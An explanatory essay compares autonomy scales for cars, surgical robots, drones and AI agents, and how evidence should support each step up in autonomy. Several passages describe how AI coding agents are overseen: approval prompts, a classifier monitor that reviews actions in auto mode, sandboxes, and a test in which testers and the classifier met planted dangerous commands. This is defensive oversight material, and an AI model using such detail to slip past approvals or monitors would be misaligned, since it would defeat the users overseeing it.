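# Autonomy Levels in Driving, Medicine, Drones and AI Agents, and the Evidence for Each Step Up

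## What changes when a machine stops advising and starts acting

An autonomy level is a grade on a scale that describes how a system and the people responsible for it divide the work. At the bottom a person does everything, and at the top the machine works alone. The first well-known scale, from 1978, covered remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Cars, medical devices and drones now have their own scales. So do AI agents, which are AI systems that can use tools to take actions such as running code, sending messages or making payments.

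These scales matter most when someone is considering a step up, which means letting a system act with less human involvement than before. Every field that takes such steps faces the same question of what people must know about a system, its errors and its surroundings before they take a person out of the decision.

### One scan, four arrangements

A hospital might use software to check chest scans for nodules, small spots that are usually harmless but occasionally early cancers. After each scan, the hospital either books a follow-up or closes the case and writes to tell the patient that nothing more is needed.

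At the most cautious hospital, the software displays a suggestion, and a radiologist reads the scan and writes the order or letter herself. At a second hospital, the software prepares the letter and sends it once the radiologist clicks "approve". At a third, the software sends every letter at five o'clock unless the radiologist has cancelled it. At a fourth, no radiologist is involved, and the software sends each letter as soon as it is ready.

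The software may be the same in all four hospitals, with the same error rate, but the result of the radiologist doing nothing differs. If she is off sick, the first two hospitals send no letters that day, while the third still sends its letters, including the wrong ones. A recommending system needs a person to carry out or approve its output. An acting system carries out its output itself, so a mistake may reach the patient before anybody looks.

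### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people remotely control undersea vehicles and their arms and sensors. Divers were reaching the limits of safe depth. Murky water and signal delays made direct remote control clumsy, and nobody could yet build a robot that would do one-off jobs alone. The compromise was a computer that handled short stretches of a task while an operator watched and could step in. One manipulator arm then under development at MIT could unscrew a nut from a bolt at the press of a button, after which control returned to the operator.

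Their scale describes ten ways of splitting a decision between a person and a computer. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, gives a version that is easy to apply to the imaginary scan software.

| Level | What the computer does | The scan software at that level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The radiologist works unaided |
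| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every follow-up that the guidelines allow |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Lists the two that fit the nodule's size |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Proposes a repeat scan in three months |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Books the scan when the radiologist clicks |
| 6 | Acts after a limited time for a veto | Books it at five o'clock unless she cancels |
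| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Books it and sends her a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | Books it; she can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person | Books it; a notice goes out only if the program selects the case |
| 10 | Acts with no regard to the person | Books it, with no notice and no way to intervene |

The computer moves from recommending to acting between levels 5 and 6. At level 5 it does the booking, but only after a person clicks to approve it. At levels 7 to 9 it has already acted, and the levels differ only in whether a person finds out. Level 6 is oddly broad, because it covers both a veto window of a week and one of five seconds, which is too short to open the image.

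The level numbers are rough labels. The National Research Council panel called its scales qualitative and relative, and did not intend them as ordinal measures. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that people had taken the level descriptions more seriously than expected. The ladder still became popular, and the driving levels of the engineering body SAE International have the same one-dimensional form.

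The National Research Council panel also used its scale to recommend how far automation should go. It favoured high levels of automation for tasks with little uncertainty and risk. For riskier tasks, it advised going no higher than level 4, where the computer suggests a preferred option. In air traffic control, for example, a computer may reasonably decide to hand an aircraft over to the next controller, because the consequences are easy to predict. Automated instructions to pilots are riskier, because a pilot may be unable to comply or may follow them incorrectly. The recommended limit depends on the task and does not take into account how good the computer is.

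### Four functions, graded separately

A single number for autonomy is imprecise and, worse, lumps together different kinds of work. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, therefore grade four functions separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. The National Research Council panel had separated three functions two years earlier, with one scale for information, one for decisions, and a choice between manual and automatic for carrying them out.

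A system can be highly automated at one function and not at another. The first hospital's scan software is highly automated at gathering information, because it fetches the patient's earlier scans by itself, and at analysis, because it measures the nodule and calculates how fast it has grown. But it only suggests a decision, and it takes no action. By contrast, a simple mailing system that sends a letter as soon as a clerk ticks a box fully automates action but none of the other three functions.

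An air traffic controller who accepts a computer's suggested instruction may either speak it over the radio or send it by data link with a single keystroke. The decision is equally automated in both cases, but the data link automates more of the action.

Separate grades also expose a weakness in the common assurance that a human makes the final decision. According to the National Research Council, software can filter information by highlighting what seems relevant or by hiding everything else. If scan software hides the images it has classed as clear, the radiologist keeps full authority over the rest but never learns of a nodule that the software missed. That system would rate low on the decision scale, even though no human reviewed the image with the nodule.

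### Capability, autonomy and permission

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that a more capable agent is not necessarily a more autonomous one. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treats this as a choice. Its running example is an agent with a fixed model and fixed tools that is asked to help a user understand the economic impact of generative AI. At a low level of autonomy, the user plans the work and the agent suggests search terms. At a higher level, the same agent drafts the plan and asks the user for comments. An agent with very narrow abilities can also be highly autonomous, such as one that can only use a calculator but runs all day in the background without supervision.

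Permission is what a system is allowed to do, not what it is able to do. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, makes the distinction visible because its user can change the agent's permissions mid-session with a keyboard shortcut. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that in Manual mode the agent needs the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In Plan mode, the agent can normally read files and write a proposal but can't make edits until the user approves. Of the four functions, Plan mode is high on gathering and analysis and close to zero on acting. In auto mode, a second model, a classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. This is a form of auto-approve, in which an agent acts without asking the user to confirm each action. A separate control, the sandbox, limits what an action can reach once it runs, so a user can restrain an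 agent by requiring more approvals or by restricting what its actions can reach.

Capability can run well ahead of the other two. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic calls this gap "deployment overhang," meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. Part of the evidence was an estimate by the evaluation group METR that Claude Opus 4.5, by now an old model, succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That is a striking level of capability, but it is weak grounds for permission because half of the attempts fail and the estimate doesn't measure the consequences of those failures.

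Some risk assessments now score these things separately. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates an agent on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, its authority to act, the systems it can reach and how far people can undo its actions. A top score on any one dimension puts the agent in the highest risk tier, so that low scores elsewhere do not average out a serious danger. Under this rule, even the unsupervised calculator agent would land in the top tier for its autonomy alone.

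### The terms of a step up

Suppose the second hospital, where the radiologist approves each letter, wants the software to send letters by itself. The hospital would first set operating limits, which are the places, conditions and tasks for which it approves the system. For example, it might approve the software only for scans of adults taken on two models of scanner. In driving, engineers call these limits the operational design domain.

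Sooner or later a scan will fall outside those limits, or the software will crash. The fallback is what happens then, and who or what must respond. The obvious choice is to pass the scan to a radiologist, if the hospital still has one who has time and is in practice. The National Research Council panel judged safety by how far the time available exceeds the time a person needs to respond and recover. It expected automation to lengthen the recovery, because controllers would know less about the traffic and their manual skills would fade.

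A safe state is a condition of acceptably low risk that a system can enter when it fails, such as a parked car. The scan software can stop and leave scans in a queue, which is safe for a few days but much less so after some months. An aircraft in flight has no equally simple safe state. Claude Code's auto mode falls back to manual approvals after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If the user is asleep, the agent presumably waits until morning, which is a good safe state for most programming work.

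Some errors need no such arrangements because people can repair them afterwards. An action is reversible if someone can undo its effects, with acceptable effort and expense, before serious harm follows. The hospital can cancel a needless booking with a phone call. It can also withdraw a letter that wrongly closed a case, but this only helps if somebody discovers the mistake before the tumour has spread, and under the new arrangement nobody routinely checks.

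The remaining terms concern evidence. Exposure is the amount of use over which people count failures, measured in miles, flight hours, patients or, for an agent, actions. A track record is the failures observed over a known exposure under known conditions. Ten thousand scans with three missed cancers would count as a track record only if the hospital knew which patients and scanners the scans came from and had followed the patients long enough to find the misses. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The hospital would use the track record in its safety case, and would also have to explain why the fallback works and why next year's patients will resemble last year's.

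### What leaves with the person

A radiologist who approves letters affects the number of errors in two ways. She catches some of the software's mistakes, and she sometimes overrules it when it was right. Let *e* be the share of scans that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that she catches, and *o* the share of its correct results that she wrongly overrules. Together they get this share of scans wrong:

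*e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *o*

Suppose the software alone gets a fraction *e* of cases wrong, and a radiologist reviewing its output corrects a fraction *c* of those errors but wrongly overrides a fraction *o* of its correct answers. Removing the radiologist then adds errors only if *e* × *c* is larger than (1 − *e*) × *o*.

In a hypothetical example, software misreads 2% of scans, and the radiologist who checks its results wrongly overrules 0.5% of the correct ones. If she catches half of the software's errors, the pair makes 149 mistakes in 10,000 scans. The software alone makes 200, so letting it act without her adds 51 mistakes. If she is tired or too trusting and catches only a tenth of its errors, the pair makes 229 mistakes, and letting the software act alone removes 29. Deciding whether to take this step therefore requires measuring the radiologist's performance as well as the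 software's error rate.

Anthropic tried to measure something close to *c* before it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, starting on August 14, 2026. It set the bar at an average user clicking through prompts, which is lower than an attentive expert but probably more realistic. In the company's experiment, 1,053 paid testers each met one planted dangerous command among ordinary approval requests, and 13.6% of them stopped it. The classifier blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers with something to lose might do better, but that is unlikely to account for so wide a gap. The experiment tested replacing a person with an automated check, which is safer than removing the person and putting nothing in their place.

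The formula treats all errors as equal, but a hospital would have to calculate each kind separately, because a wrongly closed case can lead to a death while a needless follow-up takes up a patient's morning and causes some worry. Errors can also happen all at once. One radiologist's lapses are spread over the year, but a faulty update can make software misread every scan of a certain type on the same day, in every hospital that bought the product. An average error rate measured before the update would not reflect this risk.

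Events outside a system can also make it fail. The National Research Council panel urged extreme caution with reliability figures such as 0.997, partly because analysts can only put probabilities on failures they have thought of. Its example was a construction worker with a backhoe cutting the power supply to the radar control centre that handles New York's approaches, which no analyst would plausibly have listed. People on duty cope with such events though nobody specified this as part of their job, and counts of misread scans or blocked commands don't measure how often they do. A hospital or company that removes these people has to find out what other unspecified work they were doing.

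## How autonomy is graded in cars, medical devices and drones

Cars, surgical robots and drones each have a scale that runs from 0 to 5, but the same level means different things in each field. At level 3, a driver may stop watching the road, but a drone pilot must keep watching the aircraft. A surgical robot at that level drafts a plan for operating on a particular patient and waits for the surgeon to approve it. Comparing the fields requires checking what each scale grades and at what point a person is no longer involved.

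### Cars

SAE International first issued its driving scale in 2014 as a voluntary standard, J3016. It developed the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, with the International Organization for Standardization. A standards retailer still listed that edition as current in March 2026, and no newer one seems to have replaced it.

A driving feature's level depends on who performs the driving task, who provides the fallback when something goes wrong, and whether the feature works only within set operating limits. The driving task consists of steering, controlling speed, and noticing and reacting to whatever turns up on the road. It doesn't include choosing the destination, so somebody still has to tell a level 5 car where to go.

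| Level | SAE's name | Who drives while the feature is on | Who provides the fallback | Operating limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | The driver | The driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver assistance | The driver, while the system handles either steering or speed | The driver | Yes |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | The system steers and controls speed; the driver watches the road and supervises | The driver | Yes |
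| 3 | Conditional driving automation | The system | A person who is ready to take over | Yes |
| 4 | High driving automation | The system | The system | Yes |
| 5 | Full driving automation | The system | The system | None |

Level 0 includes automatic emergency braking, because it intervenes only briefly, and conventional cruise control, because it holds a speed without reacting to the car in front. Adaptive cruise control does react to the car in front, which makes it level 1. A feature that does this and steers at the same time is level 2.

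At the top of the scale, a level 5 car must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could. It may still pull over and wait out a snowstorm too severe for a human to drive in.

### From level 2 to 3, and from 3 to 4

A level 2 car can steer itself along a motorway for an hour, and a passenger might not be able to tell it from a level 3 car. But a level 2 feature recognises only some events on the road, and the driver has to notice the rest and act without any prompt. The absence of a warning doesn't mean the car has detected the stalled lorry ahead.

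At level 3, the system performs the whole driving task within its operating limits, and the person no longer has to supervise. The system has to detect when it is about to leave those limits or has failed, and alert the person early enough for them to respond. In SAE's example, a traffic-jam feature encounters emergency crews directing cars off the freeway after a crash. The system issues a request to intervene, and the person in the driver's seat takes over driving.

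At level 3, this person no longer does the moment-to-moment driving but is still the backup for all of it. SAE calls them a "fallback-ready user". They may stop watching the road, but they must stay able to drive and respond to a request to take over. They must also react to obvious mechanical failures that trigger no request, such as a broken suspension.

Level 4 removes the backup role too, so everyone in the car is a passenger while the system is driving. The system provides its own fallback by reaching a "minimal risk condition", SAE's term for a safe state. It might pull onto the shoulder, switch on the hazard lights and call for roadside assistance. A feature designed for motorways can prompt the person in the driver's seat to resume driving when the motorway ends, but if that person is asleep, the car parks itself. A level 3 system relies on the user as its fallback, so that fallback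 fails if the user falls asleep.

Many designs could fall between levels 3 and 4, such as a car that can usually reach the shoulder by itself but sometimes needs help. SAE does not allow fractional levels such as 3.5, and it puts this car at level 3 because the car sometimes relies on a person. A level 3 car may also have an emergency routine that stops it in its lane when the user fails to respond. SAE does not count that as fallback, presumably because the stopped car is a hazard to traffic behind it. According to SAE International's *SAE Revises Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the main change in the 2021 edition was a clearer line between levels 3 and 4, which suggests that people had kept confusing them.

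Passengers also lose some authority at level 4, where the system may delay handing over control when they ask for it. A level 3 system must hand over immediately. SAE gives the example of cars travelling in a fast convoy with gaps too small for human reflexes, where the system would leave the convoy before handing over control.

### Who assigns a driving level

Manufacturers assign the levels themselves. SAE International states that a feature's level expresses what its designers intended, and that no test or set of tests can conclusively establish it. SAE also defines roles by what people are supposed to do, even when they fail to do it. A driver who neglects the road while using adaptive cruise control still counts as the driver, and a level 3 user who has improperly fallen asleep still counts as fallback-ready.

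The levels also apply to individual features, so a single car can have features at several levels. It might offer level 1 cruise control, level 2 highway assistance, a level 3 traffic-jam feature and level 4 valet parking, all on much the same hardware. "A level 3 car" therefore loosely means a car with a level 3 feature, and whether the driver may look away depends on which feature is on.

The level number also does not measure technical difficulty. Driverless airport shuttles have run at level 4 for decades, on enclosed tracks where little can get in the way. A level 3 car in mixed traffic and bad weather is a much harder engineering problem. SAE calls its levels nominal, meaning that the numbers are names and level 4 is not "better" than level 3. This is hard to accept entirely, because each level gives the machine something that the level below left to a person or ruled out. SAE does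 acknowledge that J3016 combines two separate matters, the division of work and the conditions of use, into one scale. An accurate description of any feature from level 1 to level 4 therefore includes both its level and its operating limits.

### Surgical robots

*Medical robotics* (Yang, Cambias and colleagues, 2017) proposed six levels of autonomy for medical robots. Yang, who directed a surgical robotics centre at Imperial College London, thought a classification was needed to overcome regulatory, ethical and legal barriers. The Register's *Accept for a second that robot surgeons exist* (2017) explained that the levels would make it easier to work out how much scrutiny each robot needs before it operates on patients.

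At level 0 the user controls the device, as with a prosthetic limb. At level 1, robot assistance, the robot provides mechanical help while the surgeon stays in continuous control. At level 2, task autonomy, the robot carries out a preprogrammed action. At level 3, conditional autonomy, it also generates a strategy for the particular patient. At level 4 the robot does even more under a surgeon's supervision. Level 5 is the only level with no surgeon in the loop.

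In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) searched US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) databases for clearances from 2015 to 2023. They screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots, of which 42 were at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3. The da Vinci system is at level 1 because its instruments move only as the surgeon directs. The three at level 3 mill bone for joint surgery, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles for transplants. All three were first cleared by 2015, and no new robot reached level 3 in the following eight years.

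The review also reports how many robots had clinical test data with their clearance. The share rises with the level, from 13 of 42 at level 1 to three of four at level 2 and all three at level 3. However, the FDA had no rule requiring more evidence for more autonomy. It regulated all 49 robots as Class II (moderate-risk) devices. Forty-four came through its 510(k) pathway, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Chance may also explain much of the pattern, since only seven robots were above level 1.

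Lee and colleagues worry that a series of such comparisons could let each robot be slightly more complex than its predecessor, until a highly autonomous one reaches the market because it resembles a simpler one. They also think the FDA's terminology is outdated. Since 2015 the agency has preferred the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" to stress that the surgeon directly and continuously controls the instruments, but one cleared robot, the TSolution One, mills bone by itself while the surgeon watches.

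Specialists sometimes disagree on a robot's level, as two papers from August 2026 show. *Surgery 4.0* places robotic bone milling at level 4, together with laser eye surgery. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reports that no level 4 device is in clinical use, relying on a review by Lee and colleagues that puts bone milling at level 3. It seems undisputed that the surgeon approves a plan and the robot then cuts the bone under supervision. The level 4 grade gives more weight to the cutting, and the level 3 grade to the approval.

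### Grading functions instead of machines

Grading each function separately would avoid that disagreement. The International Electrotechnical Commission did this in its technical report TR 60601-4-1, IEC (2017), which covers medical electrical equipment with a "degree of autonomy". The report considers four functions: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and executing it. These closely resemble the four that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens graded in 2000. For the bone-milling robot, the software generates the plan, the surgeon selects it by approving it, the robot executes it, and the surgeon monitors the result. As *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* explains, the six-level surgical scale simplifies this approach, and the disagreement over level 3 or 4 is one result of that simplification.

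The report is guidance for manufacturers, and BSI's *Medical electrical equipment* describes it as informative. It offers several ways to classify a device, including a descriptive method and a weighted one. Lee and colleagues complain that it concentrates on technical metrics and neglects how surgeons and robots work together. This criticism seems a little harsh, because the IEC report has sections on whether operators understand the situation, how quickly they can react, and whether they can detect errors in a highly autonomous device.

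The surgical levels fit diagnostic software badly because it performs no physical procedure. Regulators classify it by what people use its output for. A 2014 framework from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum separates software that informs a patient's care, software that drives it, for example by flagging urgent cases, and software that itself diagnoses or treats. The framework combines this role with the seriousness of the patient's condition to give a risk category from I to IV. For patients in a critical condition, software that informs care is in category II and software that diagnoses is in category IV. The driving and surgical scales would be more useful with a similar second dimension, because they grade the machine's role without accounting for how much harm a mistake could do.

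US law exempts some software that only advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device, if the clinician can independently review the basis for its advice. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify, no matter how much it leaves the doctor to decide. The imaginary scan software would therefore be a medical device in all four hospitals, including the one where it only displays a suggestion.

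### Drones

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology developed Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems, or ALFUS, as a common scale for all unmanned machines. It has three axes, which *UAS and Manned Aircraft Autonomy* (2021) summarises as mission complexity, environmental complexity and the amount of human interaction. In the middle of the scale, a system receives a goal, works out a plan and waits for a person to approve it. Further up, it carries out the plan without approval. Level 10, the highest, is for a machine that handles the hardest missions in the hardest environments much as a human would.

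Under ALFUS, a drone that inspects an empty field without help should score lower than one that works just as independently in a crowded harbour in a gale, so the scale mixes autonomy with capability. The unsupervised calculator agent would score high on independence and very low on the other two axes.

SkyGrid's *Concept of Operations for Automated Flight Rules* (2025) takes the opposite position. It holds that the level of autonomy depends only on how the person and the machine interact, not on how complex the task or its surroundings are. J3016 uses much the same logic to put an airport shuttle at level 4. SkyGrid's usage gives "autonomy" a clearer meaning, but somebody then has to record the surroundings separately, because nobody could sensibly approve a flight without knowing them.

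The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), an international group of aviation authorities, has its own automation scale. EU Drone Port's *JARUS Methodology for Evaluation of Automation* illustrates it with airspeed control. At level 0, the pilot works the throttle with no speed reading. At level 1, the system displays the speed and its limits. At level 2, the pilot sets a speed and the system adjusts the throttle to hold it. At level 3, the system chooses the speed while the pilot supervises. At level 4, the system chooses the speed and alerts the pilot only if it breaches a preset limit. At level 5, the pilot is not expected to monitor or correct the speed at any stage of the flight.

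A drone pilot can stop watching at level 4, one level later than a driver can. A drone function at level 4, where a person need not watch but must be available, corresponds roughly to a driving feature at level 3. At drone level 5, the pilot may also be unable to intervene in real time, either because there is no practical way to do so or because the designers deliberately excluded it.

JARUS's *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) states that "systems aren't automated, rather functions are automated". A drone in "follow-me" mode has to sense the person it is following, control its flight and avoid obstacles, and each function may have a different level of automation. The white paper adds that some functions, such as responsibility for the safety of an operation, may never become fully autonomous.

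Even so, JARUS uses broad categories, and it is inconsistent about where it draws the main line between them. In one passage, it describes levels 0 to 3 as centred on humans and levels 4 and 5 as centred on systems. In another, it groups levels 3 and 4 together as "machine-aided". The inconsistency matters because a level 3 function needs a pilot's continuous attention and a level 4 function does not.

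The driving scale mostly covers the user and the machine. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) also covers what the manufacturer, the operator, service providers and regulators have to do at each level. This is useful because work that the pilot no longer does often moves to one of them.

### The scales side by side

In this table, "responsible" means having to do the work. SAE describes its roles as technical, not legal, and a level 4 label does not determine who pays after a crash.

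| Scale | What it grades | Who is responsible as the grade rises | Does the grade carry an evidence requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving levels (J3016) | The driving task, the fallback and whether there are operating limits | 0–2: the driver. 3: the system drives, and a person takes over on request. 4–5: the system does both | No; the manufacturer assigns the level |
| Surgical robot levels | How much of the planning and the physical work the robot does | 0–1: the surgeon controls the device. 2–4: the robot acts under a surgeon's supervision. 5: no surgeon in the loop | No; US regulators put robots from levels 1 to 3 in one risk class |
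| Degree of autonomy (TR 60601-4-1) | Monitoring, generating, selecting and executing, each separately | Depends on the function | No; it gives guidance on managing risk |
| ALFUS | Mission, environment and independence from people | People approve plans in the middle of the scale and do less towards the top | No; it is a way of describing systems |
| JARUS levels | Each function of a drone operation | 0–2: the pilot leads. 3: the pilot supervises. 4: the pilot responds to alerts. 5: no one in real time | Not by itself; the evidence depends on the risk of the operation |

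### The case against levels

The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) has a section headed "Defining Levels of Autonomy is Not Useful". The board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, wanted the armed forces to use more autonomy, but it had seen them spend time and money on competing definitions and on development plans that used levels as milestones. Most of these plans drew on popular versions of Sheridan's work. The board thought Sheridan had provided terms for describing how a person and a machine share work at a given moment, and that planners had mistaken them for stages of development.

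No single autonomy level describes a whole surveillance flight. The drone might take off by itself and follow a route that a person chose, while an operator decides where to point the camera. If the radio link fails, it flies home on its own. A programme manager ordered to reach a particular level will tend to concentrate on what the computer can do, and may neglect the displays that let an operator see whether the computer is still doing anything useful. Defense Science Board members believed that this led to brittle designs, and that the military services had to fill the gaps with extra people. They noted that a drone patrol could easily need 170 support people, although they attributed this to demand outgrowing what designers had planned for.

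The board proposed that designers instead allocate each function to a person or a computer for every phase of a mission and at every rank from vehicle operator to commander. It also wanted designers to state the trade-offs, such as when a system that performs very well in expected conditions may adapt badly to a surprise. This advice is sensible but takes far longer to explain than a numbered level. The board's case also rests largely on what its members had seen in the military services, so it is hard to tell how much of the trouble came from using levels and how much from bad planning.

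Defenders of levels reply that laws and contracts need shared names. The purposes SAE lists for its levels include clarifying the driver's role and settling the scope of laws and standards. A legislator who wants to regulate cars that don't need a supervising driver can write "level 3 and above", and some US states have defined "autonomous" roughly that way. Heavy Duty Trucking, a trade magazine, reported that the US Department of Transportation had used the six levels in its policy on automated vehicles, and called J3016 the de facto global standard. Lee and colleagues also needed an agreed set of grades to count surgical robots by autonomy.

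SAE has also addressed much of the board's criticism in its standard, which grades features instead of whole vehicles and defines each level by the roles of both the person and the system. According to SAE International's *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (2024), the standard began with common technical terms and only later expanded to recognise human roles.

The reply holds when the levels are used as vocabulary but is much weaker when they are used as a plan, and the two uses are difficult to keep apart. The levels are numbered from 0 to 5 and named from "no" to "full" automation, so they look like steps to be climbed in order. A disclaimer on page 36 of a technical standard is unlikely to stop companies from marketing them that way.

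### Steps up that leave the level unchanged

Suppose a company is testing a taxi designed to drive without a person, while an employee sits behind the wheel, watches the road and intervenes when necessary. Under SAE J3016, the taxi is at level 4 from its first day on the road because the level follows the design intent, though many people would call it level 2. It stays at level 4 when the company takes the employee out, so the J3016 levels don't record the step up that passengers and other road users have most reason to care about.

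The level also doesn't change when a company widens the operating limits. A taxi that works on a few quiet streets in dry weather and one that covers a whole city at night in the rain can both be at level 4, but the second needs much more evidence. On the other hand, a move from level 3 to level 4 might make a car safer, because it would no longer depend on a distracted person noticing a problem in time. A regulator that demanded more evidence for each higher level could delay the safer design.

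SAE J3016 sets no requirements, and its levels are not a judgement of performance. If a feature described as level 4 sometimes relies on a remote person for its fallback, one can conclude that it is really level 3, but not that it is unsafe.

JARUS comes closest to connecting automation with evidence, because it ties the evidence needed to risk. It would have regulators consider how critical a function is to safety, how dangerous the surroundings are and how well the system keeps working when parts of it fail. Experimental technology may be acceptable where a crash would hurt nobody, but before flying in riskier airspace, the same function at the same level of automation would need a mature design and preferably a record from safer operations.

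One measure JARUS suggests is how many times per hour a system requests a human takeover, with fewer requests indicating more resilience. It proposes this only for systems that can detect when they can no longer perform a function. That condition matters because a system that fails without detecting it will also make few requests.

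## Limits on where a system may act: the approach taken with drones

A drone that crashes fairly often can still be safe for the public if it only flies over empty fields. Aviation regulators rely on this when they allow a step up in autonomy. They rarely have enough flight hours to know how reliable a new drone is, but they can limit who and what it hits when it fails.

The reasoning fits on one line:

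deaths per flight hour = losses of control per flight hour × deaths per loss of control

An operator can make the drone lose control less often, but then has to prove the improvement, which takes expensive engineering or a very large number of flights. Reducing the chance that a crash kills somebody is often cheaper, because a population map and a different route may be enough. European regulators aim for fewer than one death per million flight hours among uninvolved people on the ground. They chose this figure so that drones would pose no more risk than crewed aircraft. A drone can meet the target while losing control once in 10,000 hours if one crash in 100 would kill somebody, or once in 100 hours if only one crash in 10,000 would.

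### How the SORA risk assessment works

The Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) is a ten-step procedure for applying this reasoning to a planned flight. JARUS, which also wrote the drone automation levels, first released it in 2017. Staff from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), many other regulators and drone companies such as Wing and Zipline contributed to edition 2.5, JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). Australia and Canada recognise the method. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted the new edition in *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025).

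In Europe, SORA applies to "specific" flights, the middle of three categories, for which the operator applies to a national authority for authorisation. Low-risk "open" flights need no authorisation, and "certified" flights need much the same approval as crewed aircraft.

The operator first describes the flight and marks out where it will happen. A contingency volume surrounds the planned flight area. If the drone strays into this volume, the crew must bring it back or land it safely. The ground risk buffer is a strip of land beyond the contingency volume where a drone that has lost control should come down. The broad definition of loss of control includes any situation "whose outcome highly relies on providence".

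The operator then works out a ground risk class from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the most crowded ground beneath the flight area and buffer. A tenfold increase in population density generally raises the class by one. The operator can claim credit for measures that reduce the harm from a crash, lowering the class by one for each cut of about 90%. These measures include relying on buildings to shelter the people below, flying when few people are about, having an observer watch the ground and fitting a parachute to soften the impact.

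The air risk class, from a to d, reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. It depends on altitude, nearby airports, air traffic control and whether the land below is urban. Flying only at certain hours can lower it. For any risk that remains, the operator needs a way to notice and avoid other aircraft. This requirement is strictest in class d and does not apply in class a. EASA's example of class a is parts of northern Sweden where crewed aircraft are very rare.

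The two classes determine a Specific Assurance and Integrity Level, from I to VI, which reflects how confident the regulator must be that the flight will stay under control. The level depends mostly on the worse of the two risks. A flight in air risk class d is at level VI even over empty land, so avoiding people on the ground doesn't offset the risk of flying in busy airspace.

The level determines how much evidence the operator needs for 17 safety objectives, which include crew training, maintenance and recovery from human error. Each objective has a required "robustness", which is the lower of two ratings, one for how well a measure works and one for how certain anyone can be that it works, called assurance. At low assurance, the operator only declares that the measure is good enough. At medium assurance, the operator normally supplies evidence too. At high assurance, the authority or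 a body it designates checks the claim. An excellent parachute supported only by the operator's declaration therefore has low robustness and earns no credit.

Up to level III, authorities can accept the designer's own statement about the drone's design. Level IV requires a design verification report from EASA, and levels V and VI require a type certificate, the formal design approval that airliners also need. Commenters told EASA that the step from IV to V was too steep, but EASA made no fundamental change because it considered the extra requirements proportionate to the risk. Finally, the operator assembles everything into a portfolio, in effect a safety case.

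### The same drone over farmland and over a town

Suppose a company wants to fly a drone out of the pilot's sight, first over large farms and then over a town of family homes and low apartment blocks. The drone is 2.5 metres across and has a top speed of 30 metres per second. The example assumes air risk class b in both places to isolate the effect of the ground, though a real assessment would grade the air over the town separately.

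| | Farmland | Town | Town, with shelter and parachute credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People per square kilometre | Under 5 | Under 5,000 | Under 5,000 |
| Ground risk class before credits | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Credits | None | None | 1 for shelter, 1 for the parachute |
| Final ground risk class | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Air risk class | b | b | b |
| Assurance level | II | V | III |
| Tolerable rate of losing control | About once in 100 hours | Once in 100,000 hours | About once in 1,000 hours |
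| Evidence for the design | Designer's statement | EASA type certificate | Designer's statement |
| Safety objectives to demonstrate | 11, all but one at low robustness | 17, of which 15 at high robustness | 16, of which one at high robustness |

EASA tolerates one loss of control in 10,000 flight hours at level IV, one in 100,000 at level V and one in a million at level VI. Its notes imply one in 1,000 at level III, and continuing the pattern gives one in 100 at level II. A town may have a thousand times as many people per square kilometre as farmland, so a drone flying over the town has to lose control a thousand times less often.

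The credits in the last column lower the town flight's level by two. The shelter credit applies because a drone of this kind is unlikely to break through a roof and most residents are indoors. A parachute with high robustness would count for two classes instead of one, which would put the town flight at level II, like the flight over farmland, but EASA would have to verify the parachute. The company could then concentrate on one fairly simple part and leave the reliability of the rest of the drone largely unproven.

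The company must also consider the people nearby in case the drone flies out of its permitted area. The area to assess extends as far as the drone could fly in three minutes at top speed, in this case 5.4 kilometres. At level II, basic containment measures are enough if that area averages fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre and no crowd of more than 40,000 gathers within one kilometre of the flight. If the farm is next to a stadium with 60,000 spectators, the company needs high-robustness containment, which EASA has to verify. At level V, basic containment is enough even next to the stadium, because the drone must already meet a much stricter standard for staying under control.

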